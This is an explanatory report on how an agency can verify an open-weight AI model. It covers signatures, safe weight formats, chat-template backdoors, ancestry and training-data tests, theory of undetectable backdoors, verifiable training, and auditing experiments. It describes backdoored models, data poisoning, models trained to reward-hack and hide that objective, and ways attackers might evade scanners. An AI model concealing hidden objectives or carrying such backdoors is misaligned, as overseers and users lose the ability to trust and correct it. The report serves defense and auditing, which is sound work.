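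The officer has to get the developer's hash from a trustworthy source, because someone who can replace the weights on a download site can probably also replace the hash printed beside them, and the two will then match. Legitimate changes also alter the hash. Beam's versions store the weights at different precisions, so each has its own hash, and a fine-tuned model's hash does not resemble its parent's.

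A digital signature shows who vouches for a hash. The developer uses a secret private key to compute the signature from the hash, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one. An attacker who replaced both the weights and the hashes still couldn't sign the new hashes in the developer's name.

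In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, adopted a standard format for signing AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program computes a hash for every file in the release, including the configuration and the tokenizer, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. To verify the release, another program checks the signature, recomputes each file's hash, and compares the results with the manifest. Verification fails if any hash doesn't match. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

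*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. On an air-gapped network, the second check would catch tampering during the transfer or while the file sat on the server.

The officer must also be sure whose public key it is. OMS allows ordinary certificates, which an agency can manage itself, or Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to an identity and keeps a public log of signatures. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default because its design ensures that "any user would get the exact same model". This matters to a government because a developer, or someone putting pressure on it, could otherwise prepare a special version for one customer.

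NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. An agency that gets a Nemotron model from the catalogue can therefore confirm that the file is NVIDIA's. If the agency fine-tunes the model, it has to sign the new version itself.

### Why a compromised model can carry a valid signature

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show whether the files were compromised before signing. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. If an insider altered the weights between training and signing, or poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor, a developer would sign the compromised model in good faith. Every later signature check would succeed because the calculation involves only the key and the contents of the files.

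This has happened with ordinary software. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, says that in the attack on the software company SolarWinds, backdoored libraries went undetected for months partly because they carried a valid certificate. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the same attack as an example of leaked signing keys. On either account, a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

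Developers can shorten the unprotected period by signing earlier. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one signature at the end of training and another at publication, so that comparing them would reveal any change in between. It also proposes signed statements about a model's origin, for example that a named process produced it from named data. The signature proves who made the statement, but the customer still has to decide whether to believe it. Signed statements are useful in a contract because the supplier couldn't later deny making them. To verify a model's origin without trusting the supplier, a customer would need something like a cryptographic proof of training, which researchers are still developing.

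Hashes and signatures do not reveal changes made before publication, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, including New Zealand's NCSC and the US National Security Agency. The guidance still recommends using them.

### Weights files that can run code

A signature from a trusted developer gives some reassurance that a file is not malicious, but the file format can give more. Many older models use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call other functions on the computer. Loading a pickle file therefore means running a small program that its author wrote. A malicious author could use it to copy or alter data on the machine before the model produces any output.

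Safetensors, a newer format, holds only data, so the file contains no instructions for the loading program to run. It begins with a header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each array of weights. The numbers follow, and the program reads them into memory. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, also stores the weights only as data.

Pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular collections of model files created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. It found pickle-based models in 929 of the collections (9.3%), including some from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI. Pickle files from such companies are probably harmless, but the format doesn't guarantee this, so the customer has to check.

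Scanners can search a pickle file for suspicious instructions without running it, but harmless models use some of the same instructions as malicious ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues, and another scanner, Fickling, flagged nearly all of them. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. The team's own scanner, which takes account of how a file uses each instruction, caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The team also assembled that collection, so an attacker who studied the scanner might evade it.

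Refusing pickle files altogether is simpler for a classified network. New Zealand's NCSC advises using data-only formats wherever possible and finds they rarely have significant drawbacks. If a model exists only in pickle form, a technician can load it on an isolated machine and save the weights as safetensors. The new file will need its own hash and signature.

Data-only formats still leave some risks. The guidance describes malware hidden in pieces among a model's weights, which ordinary antivirus software may not scan. The pieces can do nothing by themselves in a safetensors file, but another program could reassemble them. The inference code may also have flaws, as several major AI libraries have had, so the agency has to check it like any other software.

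### Bundled code, tokenizers and chat templates

Some developers supply Python files with a model because standard inference software doesn't support its architecture. These files can do anything a Python program can do. But they are source code, so a programmer can read this part of a release before anyone runs it, just as with open-source software.

The tokenizer is mostly a list that assigns a number to each token, with rules for splitting up text. An altered tokenizer could give the model the wrong numbers for certain words and so change its answers, even if the weights are exactly as the developer released them. Anyone can read the list and compare the tokenizer with the original file.

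The chat template needs more care because it is a small program that runs every time someone uses the model. It marks which text came from the user and which from the operator, and adds any other text the model expects. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that a malicious change to the template can make a model misbehave under conditions the attacker chooses, without any change to its weights. A GGUF file stores the template alongside the weights, so it can contain a program even when the weights are only data.

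Large developers usually publish their models at full precision, and volunteers make many of the compressed copies that people run. An agency that downloads one of these copies is trusting a stranger as well as the developer. It can instead take the template from the developer's own release, have a programmer read it, and make the compressed copy itself. Checking templates against known originals also seems practical, because the 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 different templates.

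### Architecture and ancestry

The officer can check most of what a developer publishes about a model's architecture by reading the header of a safetensors file. For Beam, the officer can count the layers and add up the sizes of the arrays to see whether they total 501.3 billion weights. The officer can check the rest by running the model, because the output would be gibberish if the inference code combined the arrays incorrectly.

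A model's ancestry, meaning the models it was derived from, is harder to establish. An agency may need to know it to avoid models from certain countries or to determine whose description of the training data applies. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no parent listed. The site doesn't verify the parents that are listed.

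The weights can help because training normally starts from random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they have the same architecture and training data. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights a and b, it is

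cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This score is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B with the original and got 0.998. They got 0.003 when they compared the copy with an unrelated model of the same shape.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple comparison by rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a test that survives such rearrangement. A language model consists of many blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. In the simplest case a block has an input matrix and an output matrix, and the test multiplies them:

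M = W_out × W_in

Reordering the units between the two matrices leaves M unchanged. Training also gives independent models a common pattern in M, namely large values along its diagonal, which could make strangers look related. The test subtracts the average diagonal value, where d is the number of rows in M, tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

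R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

It then computes the cosine similarity between the R of each block in one model and the R of the matching block in the other, and averages the results. It classifies two models as related if their score is higher than the reference model's score with every model in a set known to be independent of it.

Among 45 pairs of small language models, with about 30 million weights each, the test scored every related pair higher than every unrelated pair. The related models included some that the researchers had fine-tuned, compressed or stripped of up to 70% of their weights. The test also correctly sorted ten public models with the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA-2 into three descendants and seven independent models.

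These results are good, but the sample is small and the method has gaps. It can compare only models with the same number of layers and the same width. A match shows that two models share ancestry but not which came first, so it does not by itself establish who copied whom. The method limits the chance of a false match to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of independent models of the same shape used for comparison. With seven, that limit is one in eight. Comparison models are scarce at very large sizes, because few organisations train such models and fewer choose identical dimensions.

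Bin Adil and Aamir built a more practical tool, which combines four kinds of comparison. It reads samples of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes and checks them against 37 well-known base models. They tested it on 15 public models whose developers had documented the parents, comparing each with eight candidate parents. The tool identified all 13 true parent pairs and made no false match among the other 107 pairs. It gives no firm answer when the evidence is weak or when two models have different numbers of layers. They used their own benchmark and do not claim that the tool can resist someone determined to evade it.

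A similarity score between two models means little unless you know how unrelated models score on the same measure. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. People argued over the figure for days until someone showed that unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

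Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights and shares none with the original, so Thakur and Khoury count it as unrelated. If an American company distilled a Chinese model, a weight comparison would show the result as independent.

Comparing outputs may give a clue in such cases. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a method that runs 250 inputs through each model and measures how similarly the models respond, whether or not they share weights. The results are meant to suggest relationships for further study. Two models can respond alike because they learned from the same web pages, so similar outputs are weaker evidence than matching weights. False accusations can also do legal and commercial harm, so *Stemma* (2026), another study of output comparison, evaluates methods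 by how many related models they find while wrongly flagging at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

A developer can also watermark a model before releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes watermarks made by adding a faint pattern to the weights or training the model to give an unusual response. These can help identify later copies, but it is still difficult to make a watermark that is both hard to notice and hard to remove.

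### Testing for training data

If a developer does not publish its training data, an outsider can try a membership test, which estimates whether a particular document was in the data. The usual starting point is the loss, the same measure of prediction error that training reduces. The tester runs the document through the model and records the probability p that it gave to each actual token t, given the tokens before it. For a document of n tokens:

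loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means the model predicted the document well, perhaps because the document was in its training data. But a model also predicts clichés and standard legal wording well without having seen the document. More careful tests therefore compare the loss with a second model's loss on the same text, or with the first model's loss on slightly altered versions of it. All of these tests need a threshold, which the tester sets using documents known to be in or out of the training data.

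These tests have performed poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The models had trained on a public collection of text, so the researchers could check the tests' answers. In most settings the tests barely beat random guessing. One reason is that developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, most of it only once or a few times, so a single document leaves little trace. Some earlier tests had succeeded because the documents outside the training data were newer than those inside it, and the tests picked up the difference in date.

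A negative result therefore doesn't show that a document was absent from the training data. The model may have trained on it once, early on, and then on trillions of other tokens. The developer may also have used a translation, a summary or a trimmed copy, which the test would treat as a different text. A positive result can be persuasive if the model recites a long, unusual passage word for word, though it might have learned the passage from a quotation elsewhere.

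Membership tests have a more basic problem for an agency worried about sabotage. The tester needs a document to test, and someone looking for doctored pages doesn't have their text. No membership test can list everything the developer used.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so users can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the seven countries' cyber agencies, set out what such a list should contain for AI. Entries for a model include its producer, the hash of its weights, the models it derives from and the techniques used to train it. Entries for each data set include its origin, how the developer processed it, and its hash. The list is voluntary, and the agencies consider it insufficient without other security tools.

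An agency could answer many of its questions from such lists if developers filled them in fully, but so far public models come with much less. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automated tool to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list was 54% complete by the tool's scoring, and the best reached 69%. Every list included basic identifying details, but only 39% named any data set. The tool collected the information on each model's page without checking whether it was true.

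Even a complete list would contain only its author's claims. The author can sign the list to prevent others from altering it. Sharif points out, in a draft proposal for a technical standard, that the common formats record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic means of verifying it. The hash of a data set lets an inspector confirm that data the developer later provides are the data on the list. It does not show that the developer trained the model on those data, or that the developer used no other data.

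### What an officer can verify

The table applies to an open-weight model whose developer has signed the release but not published the training data. "Proof" here means proof for practical purposes, assuming that the developer's signing key is secure and the agency's checking software works.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| These are the files the developer released | Verify the signature and compute every file's hash again | Proof |
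| Nothing in the release can run malicious code | Accept only data-only weights files; read the bundled code and the chat template | Proof that the weights contain no loading instructions; evidence for the code and template, as a reader can miss something |
| The model has the stated architecture | Read the header, count the weights and run the model | Proof |
| The model descends from the stated parent | Compare its weights with the parent's | Strong evidence of common ancestry if they match; nothing about which came first or about distillation |
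| The developer used the stated training data | Run membership tests and read the bill of materials | Weak evidence about particular documents; nothing about whether the list is complete |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | Any of the checks above | Nothing |

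## What theory says about the limits of testing and inspection

If an agency cannot tell from a model's files whether the model hides behaviour, it can test the model, study its weights, or ask the developer to prove how it trained the model. Mathematical results show that each of these methods has limits. Most of these results concern models much simpler than today's language models, so how far they apply depends on their assumptions.

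### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose an agency draws n inputs at random from the kind of text it expects to handle, runs the model on each, and finds no failures. The model may still fail sometimes. If it fails on a share p of such inputs, each test has a probability of 1 − p of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

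(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an agency can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. This is useful for ordinary faults, but an agency that translates 100,000 messages a day could still get up to 100 bad translations a day. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, and someone would have to judge every output.

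The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones. A model that passed tests on news articles might do much worse on intercepted phone calls. An agency that runs the model on its own network can at least draw the test inputs from its own traffic.

### Why a chosen trigger escapes

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the input on which the model fails. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a particular sequence of five, there are 100,000^5, or 10^25, possible sequences. Trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 300 billion years. Beam's larger vocabulary allows about eight times as many sequences.

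The 3/n limit is still correct for a model with this backdoor. The trigger would almost never appear in ordinary traffic, so the average failure rate is tiny. But the attacker can put the trigger into a message at any time, and the average failure rate doesn't predict how the model will respond to that message.

Some triggers are much easier to find. If the trigger is a person's name, an agency might find it by testing every name on its watch lists, but only if the testers guess what kind of trigger to look for. Testers who hold the weights can also search more cleverly than by trying random strings, and researchers have measured how well such searches work. Theorists have asked whether some backdoors would evade every search.

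### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly build the model so that a very slight change to any application would get it approved. The paper proves that in some cases the bank could not discover this with any algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

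One of their results concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can make a backdoored version of any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) such that no tester using a feasible amount of computation will find even one input where the two versions differ.

Another result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple types of model: those trained by a method called random Fourier features, and a type of neural network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that no feasible algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions and about patterns hidden in random data. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it.

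Neither type resembles a current language model, which has dozens of layers. The result about classifiers in general doesn't settle the matter for an agency with an open-weight model either, because the agency can inspect the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory beyond the 2022 results to networks with many layers. All of these results prove that such backdoors can exist, but not that anyone has put one into a language model or that a detector would miss the backdoors that less sophisticated attackers use. For the models they cover, they rule out an inspection that could certify any model as clean.

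Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors survive further training. An agency therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a model on its own records will remove an existing backdoor.

It also matters how the attacker got the backdoor into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can only mislabel training examples. The model then has to learn the rule for recognising triggers through training. A defender with the weights and an equal number of examples, correctly sorted into triggers and harmless inputs, could run the same training and learn the same rule. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and when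 it was cryptographically hard, both did no better than chance.

An agency would have difficulty getting the examples. Kaneko assumes that the defender has some, perhaps from investigating an incident, but an agency that has never seen the trigger has none. The theorem also doesn't apply to backdoors that a developer writes directly into the weights.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked a narrower question: given a model and one particular input, can a defender tell whether that input is a trigger? An agency would face this question if it screened each message as it arrived. They made it precise with a game, for models that answer only 0 or 1:

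1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest model from some class of models.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered model from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the honest model on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, at even odds, and has to say which. The defender can see the whole model and run it.

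They call a class of models defendable if some strategy wins this game with high probability whatever the attacker does. The random choice in step 2 is essential because an attacker who could choose the trigger could pick two nearly identical models, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the flexibility of the class, measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. To win, the defender trains several new models, each on a small random sample of the suspect model's answers. These samples will probably miss the few altered inputs, so the new models learn the honest behaviour. When given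 an input to check, the defender rejects the input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about it.

Large neural networks have an enormous VC dimension, but a five-token trigger might be rare enough to meet the condition anyway. However, the strategy in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders with realistic limits. They proved that if a feasible algorithm can learn any model in a class from examples of its answers, a feasible defender can also win the game for that class. The reverse is false, because some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn.

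They also found that for one very broad class, all logical circuits of reasonable size, no feasible defender can do much better than guessing. The proof assumes that an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work out how it was put together. Ordinary training is unlikely to scramble a model in that way. But researchers already struggle to work out what trained networks are computing, so a less extreme version of the problem may well affect those networks.

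Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. Changing the answer for one rare input requires an unusually long chain, and a random input seldom reaches the end of one. If the inputs are uniformly random, a defender can reject any input whose chain is too long. This takes no more time than running the tree once.

The decision-tree defence is a simple form of internal inspection, because it looks at how the model arrived at an answer. Nobody has proved that an equivalent defence works for large language models. Even a simple logical formula can contain a backdoor while each of its parts receives ordinary-looking inputs, as an example in the paper shows.

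None of these guarantees would protect a classified system unless the trigger were effectively random. A saboteur who wants to hide one person's messages would choose that person's name as the trigger. Christiano and colleagues also considered a danger that needs no saboteur, which is that training might produce a model that cooperates only when its input contains signs of a training run. That trigger wouldn't be random either. They suggest that a defender with access to the training process, including the data, might succeed where access to the finished model alone is not enough.

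### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs, an analogy credited to Or Zamir. The approach starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum like a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer soon makes an error very unlikely. The method works whichever inputs the program gets wrong,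 and the user never learns which they are.

Their definition of secure removal requires more than accuracy. The defender first chooses a source of clean models, such as the models that honest training would produce. The defender's procedure must then use the suspect model to produce something practically the same as a model from that source, so that the attacker's choices have almost no influence on the result. The procedure can either build a complete clean model or give a clean answer to one input at a time, which can take much less computation.

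The theorems require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with ordinary tests. They also require the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, which the defender generally has to assume. When the goal is a complete clean model, the proof covers patterns such as shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features of the input. When the goal is only single answers, it covers quantities that are close to a weighted sum of the input numbers, or to a polynomial in them.

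In the weighted-sum case, the defender needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of questions to put to the model doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But the cleaning loses accuracy. In the basic version, with n input variables, the suspect model must be 20n times as accurate on most inputs as the cleaned answer will be, or 20,000 times with 1,000 variables. A more refined version loses less accuracy if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

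None of these methods needs the weights, so they would work equally well on a closed model. But they do need a rule for working out the right answer from the answers to other, random questions, and translation has no known such rule. An agency could have a model translate several rewordings of a message and compare the results, but if the trigger is a person's name, the name will be in every rewording. Goldwasser and colleagues have the same objection to a related defence, which averages a model's answers over inputs close to the original, because an attacker can corrupt all the nearby inputs too. They describe their own results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

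### How a developer could prove which data it used

A developer could also give evidence about the training itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check a developer's account that is much cheaper than repeating the whole run:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document in the training data and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character of one document would change both.
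2. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier computes the seed again and checks the starting weights and the order of the data.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the documents that the developer says came just before it.
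6. The verifier repeats a few stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints, allowing for small differences between machines. These include stretches where the weights moved suspiciously far and some chosen at random.

The seed in step 1 stops a dishonest developer from choosing starting weights or an order of documents that would lead to the model it wants. The seed is also relevant to the undetectable backdoors, since Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that a proof of honest training would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the code.

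Step 5 uses the fact that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. For a document d and weights W, the test computes

M(d, W) = average loss on documents kept out of training − loss on d

M, which measures how well the model has memorised a document d, should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. Membership tests on finished models barely beat guessing, but this test uses checkpoints from just before and just after training on the document, and it pools the results for many documents. The verifier needs to sample only about 1% of the training data.

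In experiments on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the checks detected false records that joined two training runs together, contained invented checkpoints, or listed data that the model had never trained on. The new tests required about 1.3% of the original computation, not counting the repeated stretches. If that figure held for Beam's pretraining, the tests would occupy about 80 of its 6,144 processors for four weeks.

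The method has serious gaps for an agency worried about sabotage. The verifier can't run the test in step 5 on documents that the developer has left out of the record, so the only way to reveal them is to repeat the training. If a developer divides a run into 18 stretches and hides extra data in one, a verifier who repeats three at random has a one in six chance of including it. Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect small additions of data or the backdoors they might create. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which generates data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. Beam's training included about four weeks of reinforcement learning.

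Later work has made repeating parts of a training run more reliable. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, which could mask small changes. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) recorded how the original run rounded its numbers and used that record to reproduce training exactly on three types of NVIDIA processor.

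*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside the training, writes a signed log of every step with a fingerprint of the data and the weights, and repeats 1% of the steps at random. When attacks were spread evenly over the run, it caught added, removed and swapped data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found enough to poison a model. A more concentrated attack would be harder to catch. By the 3/n rule, an attacker would have to alter about 300 steps before repeating 1% of them would, alone, have a 95% chance of catching one. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the logging program.

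### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The verifier needs to trust only the cryptography and can usually check the proof within seconds. Producing the proof takes an extremely large amount of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation, using arithmetic that AI processors are not built for. Proving one step of fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the program works through the layers one at a time.

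Progress has still been quick. *zkDL* (2023) described the first such system designed for training neural networks, and showed it on a network with 10 million weights. By 2026 researchers could prove individual fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion weights, but each proof took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving Beam's four weeks of pretraining on the same processors would take more than 70 years. It would probably take longer, because that fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model, while pretraining changes every weight.

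Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proofs of full training impractical for large language models with current techniques. In their method, the developer instead commits to a fixed set of weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main parts of this proof took 131 seconds. The method would help an agency test a closed model without seeing its weights. With an open-weight model, the agency can run the test itself. In either case, the proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

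Trusted hardware takes far less computation. The processors sign a statement of which program they ran and on what data. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a prototype that used Intel and NVIDIA chips. The verifier has to trust the chip maker, which is awkward for Nemotron because NVIDIA trained the model and also makes the hardware that would attest to its training.

| Method | What the developer must record or produce | Reported cost | Largest model tried |
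|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Data, code, seed, settings and checkpoints | 1.3% of the training computation, plus repeated stretches | 1 billion weights |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training record and a log of rounding decisions | Less time and storage than cryptographic proofs | 117 million weights |
| Liu and Sharma | Signed log of every step | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion weights |
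| Trusted hardware | Statements signed by the processors during the run | Under 6% | GPT-2 |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Proof of each step | Under a second per step | 10 million weights |
| Cryptographic proof of fine-tuning | Proof of each step | Two to four minutes per step | 13 billion weights |

### Why the weights are not enough

An ordinary open-weight release contains the final weights and nothing from earlier in the run. Many different histories could have produced those weights, and a developer could easily invent one. Choi and colleagues give the simplest example, a false record in which training starts from the finished weights. All the methods in the table prevent this by tying the weights to records made during the run. A developer that didn't keep a signed log or collect statements from its processors at the time can't produce genuine ones later.

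Fully open models come closest. The 1-billion-weight model that Choi and colleagues tested was a Pythia model, and Pythia's developers publish the exact order of the training data. Outsiders could attempt some of the same checks on Olmo 3.

A developer might agree to prove its account without publishing the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the developer send the whole record to a data centre that both sides trust, where the verifier would repeat parts of the run. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and weights and later uses cryptographic proofs to answer an auditor's questions about them.

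Even a complete proof would establish only which data the developer used. If those data included doctored pages, every check would still pass.

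## Experiments in finding deliberately hidden behaviour

Most of the theorems concern simple models. The best evidence about real language models comes from experiments in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and other people, or a program, try to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count the successes and false alarms. Nobody can do this for models released to the public, because nobody knows for certain which of them are free of hidden behaviour.

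### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which teams investigate a model without knowing what its makers have hidden in it. The hidden objective was reward hacking, which means seeking a high score from whatever grades the model's work, regardless of the work's quality. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

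Four teams and one model are a small sample, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play the same game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to inspect its internals. In one example, an inspection tool led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model.

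The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to stick with an early theory. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

In repeated runs, Anthropic also found that two tools were key to winning: the internal inspection tools and a search of the training data by meaning rather than by exact words. This is the most direct experimental evidence that publishing training data helps outsiders find hidden behaviour. An agency with gpt-oss could use inspection tools but would have no training data to search, while with Olmo 3 it could do both.

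The evidence still comes from a single model. Anthropic also developed and scored the agent on the same game, which may have raised the scores. The data search was probably easier than it would be against a saboteur. Sheshadri and colleagues credit the game with inspiring one of their methods, which trains a model on documents that describe the hidden behaviour. Such documents should be much easier to find than a doctored translation that merely contains the behaviour.

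### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models, all made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained four models for each of 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, invented citations and a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They instilled the behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it, then used either weaker or stronger training to stop the model from confessing.

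The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the model under test until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
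| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside any conversation, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model finishes an answer whose opening words the tester chose, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
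| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: changing the model's internal activity to make it more candid | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, where it had learned not to reveal the behaviour. They helped only when another model generated a wide range of prompts for them, and the agent often didn't use them on its own. None of the three involves studying the weights, but they need a kind of access that the vendor of a closed model may not allow. Anyone who runs an open-weight model already has it.

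Internal inspection gave mixed results. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. In one version of it, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate patterns that people can label. But two of the tools that generate prompts each succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. No inspection tool helped the agent find this, but user sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

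How the researchers trained the model mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the models trained on documents with the weaker concealment. For models trained on example conversations with the stronger concealment, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An agency that receives a model from outside doesn't know which of these groups the model resembles.

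A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. But ten guesses are generous, and every model in the benchmark had something to find, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

### Games that include innocent models

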